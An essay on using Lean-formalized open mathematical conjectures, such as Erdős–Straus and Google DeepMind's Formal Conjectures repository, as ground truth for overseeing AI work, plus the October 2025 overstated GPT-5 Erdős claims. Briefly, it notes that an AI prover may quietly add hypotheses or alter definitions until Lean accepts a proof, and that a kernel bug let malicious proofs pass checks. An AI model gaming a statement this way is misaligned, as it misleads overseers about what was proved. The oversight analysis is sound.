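# Formalized open conjectures as tests for AI systems and their overseers

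## Formally stated open problems and the oversight question

A formalized open conjecture is an unsolved mathematical problem written in a computer language precisely enough for a program to check a proof of it. If an AI system finds a proof, the program can check it even though nobody knew beforehand whether the statement was true.

That property bears on how people can judge an AI system's answer when no person knows the right one. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods that let people judge AI work they could not produce or fully check unaided. For instance, an overseer might have a second AI system criticise the first one's answer. To test such a method, a researcher needs ground truth, meaning a trusted verdict against which to score answers or judges of answers. Ground truth usually comes from someone who knows the answer, but no such person exists for the problems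 that matter most here.

Mathematicians already face a version of this problem. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a widely used list of open problems. In Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, he describes papers of 100 to 200 pages whose authors had an AI system generate the proof, check it and write it up. He says of such a paper that "no human has read it, and no human is going to read it." The AI checker's approval may be some evidence that the proof is correct, but a reader can't tell from the approval alone how strong that evidence is.

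### The Erdős–Straus conjecture

One problem is enough to show how formal checking changes this. The Erdős–Straus conjecture, which dates from around 1948, concerns unit fractions, meaning fractions with numerator 1. In the version used here, it asserts that for every whole number n above 2 there are whole numbers x < y < z, all at least 1, with

$$\frac{4}{n} = \frac{1}{x} + \frac{1}{y} + \frac{1}{z}.$$

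For n = 5, the largest of the three fractions, 1/x, must be smaller than 4/5 but bigger than a third of 4/5, so x can only be 2 or 3. Choosing 2 leaves 4/5 − 1/2 = 3/10. Subtracting 1/4 from that leaves 1/20, which is a unit fraction, so 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. For any n, similar bounds leave finitely many choices for x and then for y, and each pair allows at most one value of z, so a computer can always decide a single case in finite time.

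According to Weisstein's *Erdős-Straus Conjecture*, Swett checked every n up to 10^14 in 1999, Salez reached 10^17 in 2014, and Mihnea and Dumitru reported reaching 10^18 in 2025. None of them found an exception. But the conjecture covers every n, and any such search leaves infinitely many unchecked. Related problems can have large exceptions. *Exceptions to the Erdős–Straus–Schinzel conjecture* (2025) proves that when a large number m replaces the 4, exceptions exist beyond roughly exp(m^(1/3)), which eventually outgrows every fixed power of m. This isn't evidence against the original conjecture, but it is a reason not to treat a long run of successes as a proof.

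A proof has to cover infinitely many cases with one argument. For even n this is easy. Write n = 2k, with k at least 2, and

$$\frac{4}{2k} = \frac{1}{k} + \frac{1}{k+1} + \frac{1}{k(k+1)}.$$

That line settles half of all cases, which checking 10^18 numbers one by one could not do. Trybushnyi (2026), in *The exponent 3/4 for the exceptional sets…*, recounts that similar identities settle every n except those that leave one of six remainders when divided by 840. Nobody has found an argument that covers all the numbers in those six classes. Trybushnyi's theorem, from November 2026, shows that any exceptions must be rare, with at most N·exp(−c(log N)^(3/4)) of them among the numbers up to N, for some constant c > 0. The explicit version for the Erdős–Straus equation applies only when N has more than 10^17 digits, and Weisstein points out that a bound like this does not rule out every exception.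 The conjecture was still open in November 2026.

### Writing the conjecture in Lean

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. Leonardo de Moura released it in 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Most mathematics in Lean builds on its main library, Mathlib. Rothgang's *Introduction to Mathlib* counts about 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions in the library, many of them automatically generated. Without such a library, someone stating a conjecture about primes or graphs would first have to define those terms.

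The following statement is adapted from Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 242*, an entry in the company's public Formal Conjectures repository:

```lean
theorem erdos_straus (n : ℕ) (hn : 2 < n) :
    ∃ x y z : ℕ, 1 ≤ x ∧ x < y ∧ y < z ∧
      (4 / n : ℚ) = 1 / x + 1 / y + 1 / z := by
  sorry
```

The first line introduces a natural number n and the assumption, labelled `hn`, that n exceeds 2. The symbol ∃ means "there exist" and ∧ means "and". A proof belongs after `by`, where `sorry` is a placeholder until someone finds one. A conjecture written this way, with the proof left blank, is a formal statement.

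Small changes to the formal statement can make it trivial or false. The ℚ makes Lean treat 4/n as a rational number. Division of natural numbers in Lean discards the remainder, so with ℕ instead, 4/5 would equal 0. The conjecture would then be trivial. For n of 5 or more, any x, y and z above 1 make both sides 0, and for n = 3 and n = 4, the values 1, 2 and 3 work. If the statement included n = 2 and still required three distinct fractions, it would be false, because 4/2 = 2 and three distinct unit fractions add up to at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, which is less than 2. Formal statements that miss the mathematicians' meaning in such ways are called misformalizations, and Lean can still verify a proof of one.

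To prove something, a person or an AI system replaces `sorry` with tactics, which are commands that build a proof. The case n = 5 needs only one, a Mathlib tactic for numerical calculation:

```lean
example : (4 / 5 : ℚ) = 1 / 2 + 1 / 4 + 1 / 20 := by
  norm_num
```

Each Lean tactic produces a proof term, a fully explicit proof in Lean's core logic, which the kernel then accepts or rejects. The Lean Language Reference, the official manual, describes the kernel as a minimal program that only checks these terms, so a bug in a tactic does not endanger the soundness of the whole system. For the same reason, the kernel checks a proof the same way whether a person or an AI system wrote it, however they wrote it and however long it is.

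Every proof also depends on axioms, statements that Lean takes as given. The standard ones are `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. Lean turns each `sorry` into an additional axiom, `sorryAx`, which in effect assumes whatever is missing. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, a theorem can show the editor's check marks for a finished proof while something it depends on still contains a `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom the proof depends on, including `sorryAx` if anything is missing.

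The manual sets a stricter standard for AI-generated proofs than for a colleague's work. It puts unreviewed AI proofs in the same class as malicious code, which may mislead the user or exploit a bug. For high-risk cases it recommends Comparator, a tool that builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment, replays it through the kernel and compares the theorem with a trusted copy of the statement. A user of Comparator must still trust Lean's logic, the kernel's code, the tool and its sandbox, and whoever wrote the trusted statement. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) records the repair of a kernel bug that let a malicious program get any theorem accepted, even through Comparator.

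No software can remove the need to read the statement. Trybushnyi, who used Anthropic's Claude models to write the Lean code and draft some of the proofs, restated the main theorems in a separate file that uses only Mathlib's definitions. A reader can learn from that file what the kernel accepted, without reading the thousands of steps in the proofs. Reading the file is far less work than refereeing the paper, but it requires a person who understands both the mathematics and Lean.

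### Success settles the statement, failure does not

Resolving a conjecture means proving it or its negation. Once the kernel accepts either proof, with no axioms beyond the standard three, the formal statement is settled to the extent that one trusts the software. The number of earlier failures and the prover's reputation don't matter.

A failed attempt doesn't show whether the statement is true. Suppose an AI system spends its whole budget on the Erdős–Straus conjecture and submits nothing. The system might have been trying to prove a false conjecture, or the conjecture might be true but too hard for it. It might also have found a correct argument in ordinary prose, then run out of money while proving in Lean a standard theorem that Mathlib lacks.

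In *FrontierMath Erdős*, a test of AI systems on open problems, Adamczewski and Bloom report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved problems 548 and 571, each in one of three attempts. Someone who had seen only the failed attempts would have had no grounds for thinking either conjecture false, or even beyond the model's reach.

Adamczewski and Bloom mention as a caveat that a conjecture could be independent of Lean's axioms, so that neither it nor its negation has a proof. If the Erdős–Straus conjecture were independent, it would be true but unprovable from those axioms. A finite search decides each n, so any counterexample would yield a disproof in Lean, and if no disproof exists, there is no counterexample.

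Because of this asymmetry, oversight researchers get ground truth only for the problems that someone resolves. Those problems are probably not a representative sample, since people tend to resolve the easier ones first, and any test of overseers that uses them has to account for that.

### Four kinds of test

Mathematical tests for AI systems differ mainly in where the ground truth comes from.

- Some tests use problems with published answers. They are cheap to grade, but a model may have met the solutions in its training data (contamination), and the tests wear out: *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper on Google DeepMind's repository, puts leading systems above 99% on MiniF2F, a set of high-school-level problems.
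- In other tests only the authors know the answers. This guards against contamination while the secret holds, at the price that outsiders cannot easily rerun the test, and the authors can only set problems that they or someone they know can answer.
- A third approach takes open problems whose solution is a checkable object, such as a graph or a polynomial that is hard to find but easy for a program to verify. Most open problems ask for a general proof instead, and if the object doesn't exist the task has no solution; the makers of one such collection, FrontierMath: Open Problems, estimate that this is so for 10–40% of its problems.
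- Finally, a test can pose open problems and require a formal proof. General claims then become eligible, and false conjectures remain solvable because a disproof counts, but the solver must put every step into Lean and somebody must first get the statement right.

The Erdős–Straus conjecture shows why the last two differ. A counterexample would be a single n, which could be checked by a finite search that finds no solution. If the conjecture is true, no such n exists, and showing that requires a proof.

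### Erdős and Bloom's list

Many of the formal statements that AI systems have attempted go back to Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of questions in papers and letters. He offered cash prizes for many of them, from $10 or $25 up to thousands of dollars for those that seemed important or difficult. When he died in 1996, the questions were scattered across more than a thousand papers.

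Bloom found it hard to keep track of which of Erdős's problems had been solved, so in early 2023 he began collecting them, at first for personal use. The collection became erdosproblems.com, which started with a couple of hundred problems. Where Erdős had been vague, Bloom worked out the most sensible reading. Quanta Magazine reports that by August 2026 the database held 565 solved problems and 652 open ones, where "open" means only that the site's maintainers know of no solution. A discussion forum added in August 2025 attracted professionals and hobbyists, and AI companies saw the list as a ready-made benchmark.

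Bloom has criticized that use. The problems, Bloom writes with Adamczewski, "vary hugely in difficulty, importance, and the amount of effort" put into them. A bare count of "Erdős problems solved" doesn't reflect these differences. Many of the problems that AI systems solved were obscure, had been forgotten until the website revived them, and needed only straightforward modifications of known techniques. Others, including the unit distance conjecture (problem 90), which an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026, were famous in their field and had remained unsolved despite numerous papers.

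Lean cannot show which problems are interesting. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, told the Simons Foundation that journals judge whether a paper's mathematics is both correct and interesting, and that Lean evaluates only correctness. For example, it will certify the trivial fact that 17 plus 18 equals 35. For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom therefore picked by hand the open problems that looked most difficult and interesting, a choice Bloom calls "very personal and subjective". The selected problems include the Erdős–Straus conjecture, which none of the five AI models that Adamczewski and Bloom tested resolved.

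## Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures repository

Formal Conjectures, which Google DeepMind made public in May 2025, is a collection of several thousand Lean statements, including one of the Erdős–Straus conjecture. By then, Lean users had formalized many theorems and their proofs, but comparatively few unsolved problems. The README describes the collection as a benchmark for AI provers and a way to clarify exactly what each conjecture means. Anyone may contribute, and because an open problem has no known proof to test a new statement against, the maintainers spend much of their effort finding incorrect statements.

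### Erdős problem 918, from source to correction

Problem 918 on Bloom's list concerns infinite graphs. A graph consists of points, called vertices, and edges that join some pairs of them. Its chromatic number is the smallest number of colours needed to colour the vertices so that no edge joins two of the same colour. An infinite graph may need infinitely many colours, and infinite sets come in different sizes. The set of natural numbers has size ℵ₀, the next larger size is ℵ₁, and the one after that is ℵ₂. The first part of the problem is whether some graph with ℵ₂ vertices has chromatic number ℵ₂ even though every subgraph with ℵ₁ vertices has chromatic number at most ℵ₀.

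Under the procedure in Google DeepMind's *Ways to contribute*, someone who wants to add a problem like this opens an issue on GitHub, the site that hosts the repository, and then submits a Lean file with the statement, a reference to its source and some tags. In the repository's current notation, the corrected statement of problem 918 looks roughly like this:

```lean
@[question, category research open, AMS 5]
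theorem erdos_918_first_part :
    ∃ (V : Type u) (G : SimpleGraph V),
      G.chromaticCardinal = ℵ_ 2 ∧ #V = ℵ_ 2 ∧
      ∀ S : Set V, #S = ℵ_ 1 →
        (G.induce S).chromaticCardinal ≤ ℵ₀ := by
  sorry
```

Here V is the set of vertices, G is the graph, and `#` gives the size of a set. `G.induce S` is the induced subgraph on S, which keeps every edge of G between two vertices of S. The tag `research open` means that mathematicians have not accepted any solution, and `AMS 5` is the American Mathematical Society's code for combinatorics. The tag `question` means that the source asks a question, so proving the negation is as good as proving the statement.

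An earlier internal draft had an equals sign where the last line now has ≤. The discrepancy goes back to the literature. Erdős and András Hajnal wrote "at most ℵ₀" in 1968, but Erdős's 1969 paper left out "at most". With the equals sign, no graph meets the condition. Suppose one did, and pick any ℵ₁ of its vertices. By assumption, ℵ₀ colours are enough for them. But ℵ₁ is too large to be a union of countably many countable sets, so some single colour must cover ℵ₁ of the vertices. No edge joins two vertices of the same colour, so the subgraph on them needs only one colour, whereas the draft required exactly ℵ₀ colours for every subgraph of that size.

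*Formal Conjectures* credits a trivial solution for induced subgraphs to AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind theorem prover that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Commenters on Bloom's site had noticed the same problem for general subgraphs, where it is easier to see because one can keep ℵ₁ vertices and delete all the edges. Writing ≤ fixes both versions and makes the choice between induced and general subgraphs irrelevant, since deleting edges never raises the chromatic number.

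People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics must review every public submission. Contributors wrote the early statements by hand, but most now use AI tools. Reviewers use language models to compare statements with their sources, and AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove submissions before the maintainers merge them. AlphaProof and outside systems keep trying afterwards. When an attempt succeeds, someone has to read the result. If the formal statement turns out to be wrong, the maintainers correct it and the attempts start again. If it is right, they change its tag to `research solved` and link to the formal proof.

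A problem can also be tagged as solved because experts accept a prose proof, even if no one has formalized it in Lean. In the May 2026 version of the paper, only 17.3% of the 836 solved research statements had a known formal proof.

Solved statements also help reviewers. A contributor who introduces a new definition is supposed to add small facts about it that should obviously hold, and ideally prove them. If Lean accepts a disproof of one, the definition is wrong. In *Discussion*, the launch thread on the Lean community's chat server, Firsching (2025) gave this kind of test as a reason for including solved variants of open problems.

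In the same thread, Rutgers mathematician Alex Kontorovich described using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to draft a formal statement of the Bateman–Horn conjecture, which predicts how often several polynomials take prime values simultaneously. The draft took about 15 seconds. Will Sawin, another mathematician, then noticed that the constant in the formula was missing a factor, the product of the polynomials' degrees. Paul Lezeau, one of the repository's maintainers, noticed that the statement allowed constant polynomials, for which the prediction fails. Kontorovich joked that AlphaProof could now solve the conjecture "in the negative".

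Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, objected that it isn't clear an AI draft saves any work if a person has to check every detail. Kontorovich answered that editing a draft is much easier than writing one. The project's later reliance on AI drafting suggests that contributors mostly came to agree with Kontorovich, though it doesn't show that checking got easier.

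### Problems that ask for a value

Some problems don't ask whether a statement is true. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem asks for the smallest number of colours with which one can colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. If the formal statement contained a guess at the number, it would pose a different and possibly false claim. The repository therefore leaves two blanks:

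```lean
def hadwiger_nelson.answer : ℕ := sorry

@[question value]
theorem hadwiger_nelson :
    UnitDistancePlaneGraph.chromaticNumber =
      hadwiger_nelson.answer := by
  sorry
```

A solver first replaces the upper `sorry` with a number and then the lower one with a proof that the number is right. Someone who filled in 7 would have to prove that seven colours are enough and that six are not. Lean rejects any proof of a wrong value, so a guess alone is not enough. For a solved problem, the maintainers can hide the known value by restoring the upper `sorry`, to test whether an AI system finds it.

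The declaration `ℕ` in the first line also fixes the answer's type. Without a declared type, the solver's answer would change the meaning of the question. *Formal Conjectures* gives the example 1 / 2 * 2 = `sorry`, which a solver could make true with 0 if Lean reads the numbers as natural numbers, or with 1 if it reads them as rationals.

Lean can't check whether an answer is informative, so a solution that its kernel accepts can still fail to solve the problem. Suppose a problem asks which natural numbers have some property P. The set {n | P n}, meaning "the numbers that have property P", is a correct answer with a one-line proof, but a mathematician learns nothing from it. The README says that judging whether an answer amounts to a solution is outside the repository's scope, so a person or another AI system has to do that.

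The current notation replaced `answer(sorry)`, which put the blank inside the theorem. One reason for the change was to make statements easier to check with external tools such as Comparator. Another was that the old notation could leave a yes-or-no question with no provable answer. If a statement introduced a variable n before the question, "True" asserted that the property held for every n and "False" that it held for no n, so neither could be proved if it held for only some n.

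### Size and composition

The latest version of the *Formal Conjectures* paper, from autumn 2026, counts 7,559 statements, of which 1,642 are open. The May 2026 version counted 2,615, of which 1,029 were open. Most of the growth was in solved problems, which rose from 836 to 2,923, and in supporting material such as tests and textbook facts.

| Source | All statements | Open | Open in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
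| Erdős problems | 3,424 | 827 | 551 |
| Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) | 1,800 | 190 | 22 |
| Wikipedia | 879 | 286 | 208 |
| Individual papers | 360 | 97 | 65 |
| Ben Green's list of open problems | 284 | 98 | 83 |
| All others | 812 | 144 | 100 |
| Total | 7,559 | 1,642 | 1,029 |

These figures count statements, and one problem often has several, such as a special case or a stronger variant. The 827 open Erdős statements outnumber the 652 open problems listed on Bloom's entire site in August 2026. A system that resolves five open statements may thus have resolved five problems or five parts of one.

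About 62% of the statements are tagged as number theory and 31% as combinatorics (a statement may have both tags). The next most common subject, convex and discrete geometry, accounts for 5%. The maintainers said in May that they wanted to broaden the range of subjects, but number theory's share has since grown from 59%, and the number of quantum theory statements has only gone from 174 to 175.

The repository leans toward number theory and combinatorics partly because it draws on the problems of Erdős, who worked mostly in these areas, and partly because Mathlib lacks definitions that other problems need. The repository keeps its own stock of missing definitions, which grew from 88 files to 251 between the two versions and includes Turing machines and the density of sets of integers. Still, a problem that needs pages of definitions is less likely to be included than one that needs a line.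 A success rate on these statements therefore mainly reflects performance on number theory and combinatorics problems that are short to state, and there is no strong reason to expect the same rate in, say, algebraic geometry.

### Three levels of misformalization

*Formal Conjectures* sorts the 291 misformalizations that contributors have fixed by where the error came from.

| Level | Kind of error | Cases fixed |
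|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic (such as a misplaced bracket) | 9 |
| Translation | Semantic (a misunderstanding of how Lean represents something) | 103 |
| Translation | Misrepresentation (such as a lost hypothesis or a wrong quantifier) | 140 |
| Underspecified | Implicit convention in the source | 23 |
| Source | Reporting (a change as later texts repeat the problem) | 15 |
| Source | Mathematical (an error in the problem itself) | 1 |

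At the translation level, the source is clear but the Lean version contains an error. One file defined a polynomial with odd coefficients by requiring the coefficient of xⁱ to be odd for every natural number i. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every i, and those above its degree are 0, which is even. No polynomial satisfied the definition, so any claim about all such polynomials was automatically true. The correction requires odd coefficients only for i up to the polynomial's degree.

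The Lean version of Problem 944 had a quantifier error. The problem asks whether graphs of a certain kind exist, but the Lean version fixed the set of vertices before asserting that a graph existed, so it required a suitable graph on every possible set of vertices, even a set with only one vertex.

An underspecified source is accurate but leaves out details that experts fill in themselves. Problem 58 on the list kept by Ben Green, a number theorist at Oxford, concerns two sets A and B of whole numbers between 1 and N, each with at least N^0.49 members. The question is whether some sum a + b, with a from A and b from B, must be composite. Number theorists take this to be about large N, but the Lean statement covered every N of at least 1. When N = 1, both sets must be {1}, and the only sum, 2, is prime. This settles the Lean statement but has no bearing on Green's question, so the corrected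 version covers only sufficiently large N.

Errors at the source level occur when the text the formalizer worked from does not express what its author intended. In Problem 918, for example, the Lean draft faithfully reproduced a wording that had lost two words between 1968 and 1969. Someone who knew Lean but not the problem's history could not find the mistake by comparing the draft with that source. The only case the paper classes as a mathematical error in the source is Erdős problem 728, whose wording left out a bound that made the question difficult.

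Finding errors in the source can help mathematicians who don't use Lean. Erdős problem 978 concerned whether, for a polynomial f of degree k, infinitely many values f(n) are free of (k−2)th powers, meaning that no prime p has p^(k−2) dividing f(n). Attempts to formalize it showed that the question needed more hypotheses. For k = 3, no prime may divide f(n), so only the values 1 and −1 qualify. If some p^(k−2) divides every value of f, the answer is trivially no. Bloom's site now includes conditions that exclude both cases.

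Translation errors make up 252 of the 291 cases, or 87%. I would not assume the same share holds among the errors that remain, which have not been counted directly. A Lean expert can spot and repair a translation error without being an expert on the problem, so people are most likely to find these errors. The total was already 291 in the May version of the paper, when the repository was about a third of its present size, so it probably leaves out many of the statements added since.

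### Why an easy proof is suspicious

AI provers have been good at finding misformalizations because the errors often allow trivial cases, such as N = 1 or a graph with a single vertex, and a prover that searches for any valid argument will use them. In May 2026, the maintainers reported that inspecting AlphaProof's successes across the repository mainly revealed wrong statements.

Some invented numbers show why one would expect this. Suppose that 10 out of 100 formal statements of problems that specialists have failed to solve misstate the problem, and that the error makes 5 of those 10 easy to prove or disprove. A prover that can resolve those 5 and only one of the 90 correct statements will resolve six in total, five of them wrong. A much better prover that can resolve 15 of the 90 will resolve 20 in total, with the same five wrong. So an easy proof has become weaker evidence of a wrong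 statement as AI systems have improved. Someone still has to check each proof, and the maintainers inspect every claimed result on an open statement by hand.

Mathematicians have adopted the same habit. When news spread in November 2025 that an AI system had proved Erdős problem 124, Buzzard's first response in Nguyễn's thread, *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), was to ask someone to confirm that the formal statement was right.

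This method misses errors that leave a statement hard. Of the two mistakes in the Bateman–Horn draft, only allowing constant polynomials makes the conjecture easy to refute. The missing factor makes its prediction wrong by a fixed multiple, but to refute that, a prover would have to know fairly precisely how often some polynomial of degree 2 or more takes prime values, which is the hard part of the original problem. AlphaProof might have failed for years on a version with only this mistake, and its failures would have looked just like failures on a correct statement. A mathematician who knew the formula noticed the missing factor.

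### The frozen sets

The repository changes every week, so two AI systems tested a month apart face different problems, which makes them awkward to compare. Even an unedited statement can change its meaning when Mathlib changes a definition. The maintainers therefore publish numbered snapshots, each tied to a version of Lean. They never alter a published snapshot and put corrections in the next one.

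They drew two random sets of 100 statements from the first snapshot. Every system began with a score of zero on the set of open statements, FC100OpenSet1, because nobody knew of a formal proof of any of them. The score was still zero in the May 2026 paper. By the latest version, about half a year later, the maintainers had reclassified 17 of the 100 as solved. Thirteen had received formal proofs, one followed from another result, and three had already been settled in the literature.

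Those three matter for claims about contamination because their solutions could have been in a model's training data. Three in a random sample of 100 suggests about 30 among the 1,029 open statements at the time, but a sample this small is compatible with a total from about 6 to 88. The real figure could also be higher, because the maintainers can only count solutions that someone has found.

The other set, FC100SolvedSet1, tests whether an AI system can produce a Lean proof of a known result. In the May version, AlphaProof proved 45% with 1,000 simulations (steps in its search through possible proofs) per problem, and 50% with 16,000. A development version of AlphaProof Nexus, the system that Google DeepMind also ran on 353 Erdős statements, proved 66%. The systems differ in design and in the resources they used. The larger AlphaProof setting took about 0.8 hours on one of Google's AI chips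 per attempt, while AlphaProof Nexus cost up to $100 per problem. It's unclear how much of the gap comes from design and how much from resources.

The scores are also less impressive than they first look, because only 50 of the 100 statements in the set are research results, according to the paper's latest version. The others are 34 tests, 9 basic facts about new definitions and 7 textbook statements. The May version described all 100 as solved research statements, but the maintainers had sampled from everything that was not open. A system could in principle score 50% without proving any research results, though a score of 66% requires at least 16.

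An audit then found that 14 statements in the solved set did not match the problems they were meant to formalize. Some errors of this kind make a statement false, so no system can prove it, and others make it easier than intended. Comparisons between systems remain reasonably reliable, since all of them face the same flawed statements, but an absolute score could be off by several points in either direction. The audit's implications for review worry me more. People had checked these statements before accepting them, and for solved problems they could consult a known proof. Open problems have no known proof to consult, so I would guess that the error rate there is at least as high among statements of similar difficulty.

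The maintainers have since released a second pair of sets, with problems chosen by hand. The open set contains mathematically important problems whose statements the maintainers were confident about. The solved set contains research results that had no formal proof at the time. This should reduce both problems, but results on the new sets can no longer be used to estimate anything about the repository as a whole.

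### Statements that came before the proofs

When one person or company produces a proof, its formalization and the formal statement, a reader has to check whether the statement was changed to fit what could be proved. This can happen without dishonesty. An AI system that fails to prove a theorem in Lean may add a hypothesis or adjust a definition until the kernel accepts the proof. Using a statement that other people wrote and reviewed earlier prevents this. Each version of a file in the repository has a permanent identifier, so anyone can see what the statement was before the proof existed.

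According to *Formal Conjectures*, three of the best-known AI results of 2026 could be checked this way because the repository already had statements of the problems. The benefit varied a good deal among the three.

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that take n complex numbers to n others by polynomial formulas. The Jacobian determinant of such a map is non-zero wherever the map is invertible close to a point. The conjecture asserted that if the determinant is a non-zero constant, the whole map has a polynomial inverse. On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions, found with the AI model Claude Fable. What's new's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on Terence Tao's blog, writes it out in full:

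$$\begin{aligned}F(x,y,z) = \big(&(1+xy)^3z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy),\\ &y + 3x(1+xy)^2z + 3xy^2(4+3xy),\\ &2x - 3x^2y - x^3z\big)\end{aligned}$$

The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet F sends the three points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. A computer algebra program can confirm this in seconds. Lean checks appeared the same day, and Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified the map in Isabelle/HOL, a different proof assistant. Having an existing formal statement added little certainty, but it did define the scope of the claim: the example refutes the conjecture for n = 3 and above, and n = 2 was still open when Tao wrote.

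The wording matters much more for the Navier–Stokes problem. The equations describe the motion of fluids, and the question is whether a flow that starts smoothly can develop infinite speeds in finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for the answer, set out four alternatives in 2000. A and B state that flows without an outside force always stay smooth, while C and D state that a flow can break down when a smooth outside force is allowed. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on September 8, announced an internal system's proof of C and D, in which a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest.

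C is not simply the negation of A, since a breakdown under a force doesn't show that an unforced fluid can break down. But the official wording accepts the forced version as a solution and specifies how smooth the force must be, so OpenAI did not pick a convenient variant. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to formalize the argument in Lean, so the same company's systems wrote both the argument and its formal version, and nobody outside had seen either. An existing Lean statement helps a lot in that situation, because outsiders can compare the final theorem with a short text that predates it and let the kernel check the proof.

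The Hopf problem, which dates from 1947, is whether the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, roughly a consistent way of labelling its points, region by region, with triples of complex numbers. Alpöge announced in August 2026 that it does, in a paper of nearly 100 pages written with Claude. Kakaes reports in *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's dispatch on mathematics and AI, that the Stanford geometer Mohammed Abouzaid called the paper "so poorly written that it will take a while to check". There was reason to doubt the result, because an influential 1996 paper had claimed the opposite.

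Boris Alexeev of OpenAI then proved a version of the statement in Lean. Abouzaid said this was making mathematicians confident in the answer, but they had only begun to work out Alpöge's argument and how it relates to the formal proof. Kakaes also reports that Phillip Engel of the University of Illinois in Chicago had written a clearer explanation of the argument and was convinced after doing the computations. Lean's kernel checked only Alexeev's proof of the formal statement, so Alpöge's paper could still contain mistakes that aren't in the Lean version.

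## The October 2025 claim that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems

A claim that an AI system has solved an open problem is true only if the solution is correct and nobody had found one before. Lean can check only whether the solution is correct. In October 2025, a senior manager at OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems, but mathematicians had published those solutions years or decades earlier.

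### From one problem to ten

Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* traces the episode to an evening when Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, was browsing Bloom's site. Problem 339 looked too easy to still be open. It concerns additive bases of order r, which are sets of whole numbers such that every sufficiently large whole number is the sum of at most r members of the set. The square numbers, for example, are a basis of order 4. The problem asks whether, for every basis of order r, the sums of exactly r different members must make up a non-vanishing share of the whole numbers.

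When Sawhney had searched for such problems on Google before, a reference would eventually turn up. This time Sawhney gave GPT-5 Pro a screenshot of the problem's page, and the first query found a published solution. A search by hand would have been slow, according to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), because Erdős and Ronald Graham had posed the question in a 100-page paper full of other problems, and roughly 700 later works cite that paper.

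Sawhney then contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician who had recently gone on leave to work for OpenAI. They asked GPT-5 about every problem that Bloom listed as open, using thousands of queries, many of them automated. Each prompt contained a link to the problem or a screenshot of it, and an instruction to search the internet for a solution or partial progress even though the problem was marked as open on the site. GPT-5 also helped filter the responses.

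The search located published solutions to ten problems (223, 339, 494, 515, 621, 822, 903, 1043, 1079 and the second part of 883). Sellke posted at the time that it had also found partial progress on eleven others. The November paper counts only ten of those eleven and lists problem 1041 separately, because for that problem the search had only led to the correction of a misprint.

### How the wording changed

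Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, had announced the first result around October 11. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) quotes his post, which clearly did not claim a discovery. It called GPT-5 Pro "superhuman at literature search" and put "solved" in quotation marks because the model had found that someone had solved problem 339 two decades earlier.

Sellke's post about the larger search reported solutions to ten problems "listed as open". This was also accurate, but it relied on readers knowing that a problem listed as open may already have been solved. "Found solutions" can mean locating existing solutions or working out new ones, and a reader who takes "listed as open" to mean "open" will assume the solutions are new.

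Bubeck promoted the larger search on Friday, October 17. The Decoder criticizes him for using the ambiguous phrase "found solutions" even though he knew what GPT-5 had contributed. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, went further and wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", which had "all been open for decades". Weil's claim was false rather than ambiguous because it called the problems "previously unsolved" instead of "listed as open".

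Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*). GPT-5 had only found papers that Bloom did not know about. Demis Hassabis, who runs the rival Google DeepMind, called the affair "embarrassing". Weil's post disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologized.

Bubeck deleted the Friday post as well, at first saying that people had misunderstood it. Bubeck then wrote a longer post, which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes in *Erdosgate*. In it, Bubeck conceded that the earlier posts had "created a lot of unnecessary confusion" and explained that the excitement was about finding and connecting existing knowledge, not about new results. Bubeck also said that the joking tone of the first post no longer suited the moment.

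### Why the solution to problem 515 was hard to find

Problem 515 concerns entire functions, which are functions of a complex number that have a derivative everywhere, such as polynomials and e^z. If f is an entire function but not a polynomial, must there be a path γ running off to infinity for which

$$\int_\gamma |f(z)|^{-\lambda}\,|dz| < \infty \quad \text{for every } \lambda > 0\,?$$

For e^z, the positive real axis works, because the integrand there is e^(−λx) and the integral is 1/λ. The hard part is showing that every such function has a single path that works for every λ.

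A 1984 paper settles the question without ever posing it. It studies integrals of e^(−F), where F is a subharmonic function, meaning that its value at the centre of a circle is never more than its average around the circle. (Bubeck and colleagues print this inequality backwards.) When f is entire, λ log|f| is subharmonic, and

$$e^{-\lambda \log|f(z)|} = |f(z)|^{-\lambda}.$$

Erdős's integral is therefore a special case of those in the paper. But the paper mentions neither Erdős nor the problem, so a search for either would miss it. The problem's most distinctive feature is a formula, which is awkward to type into a search engine.

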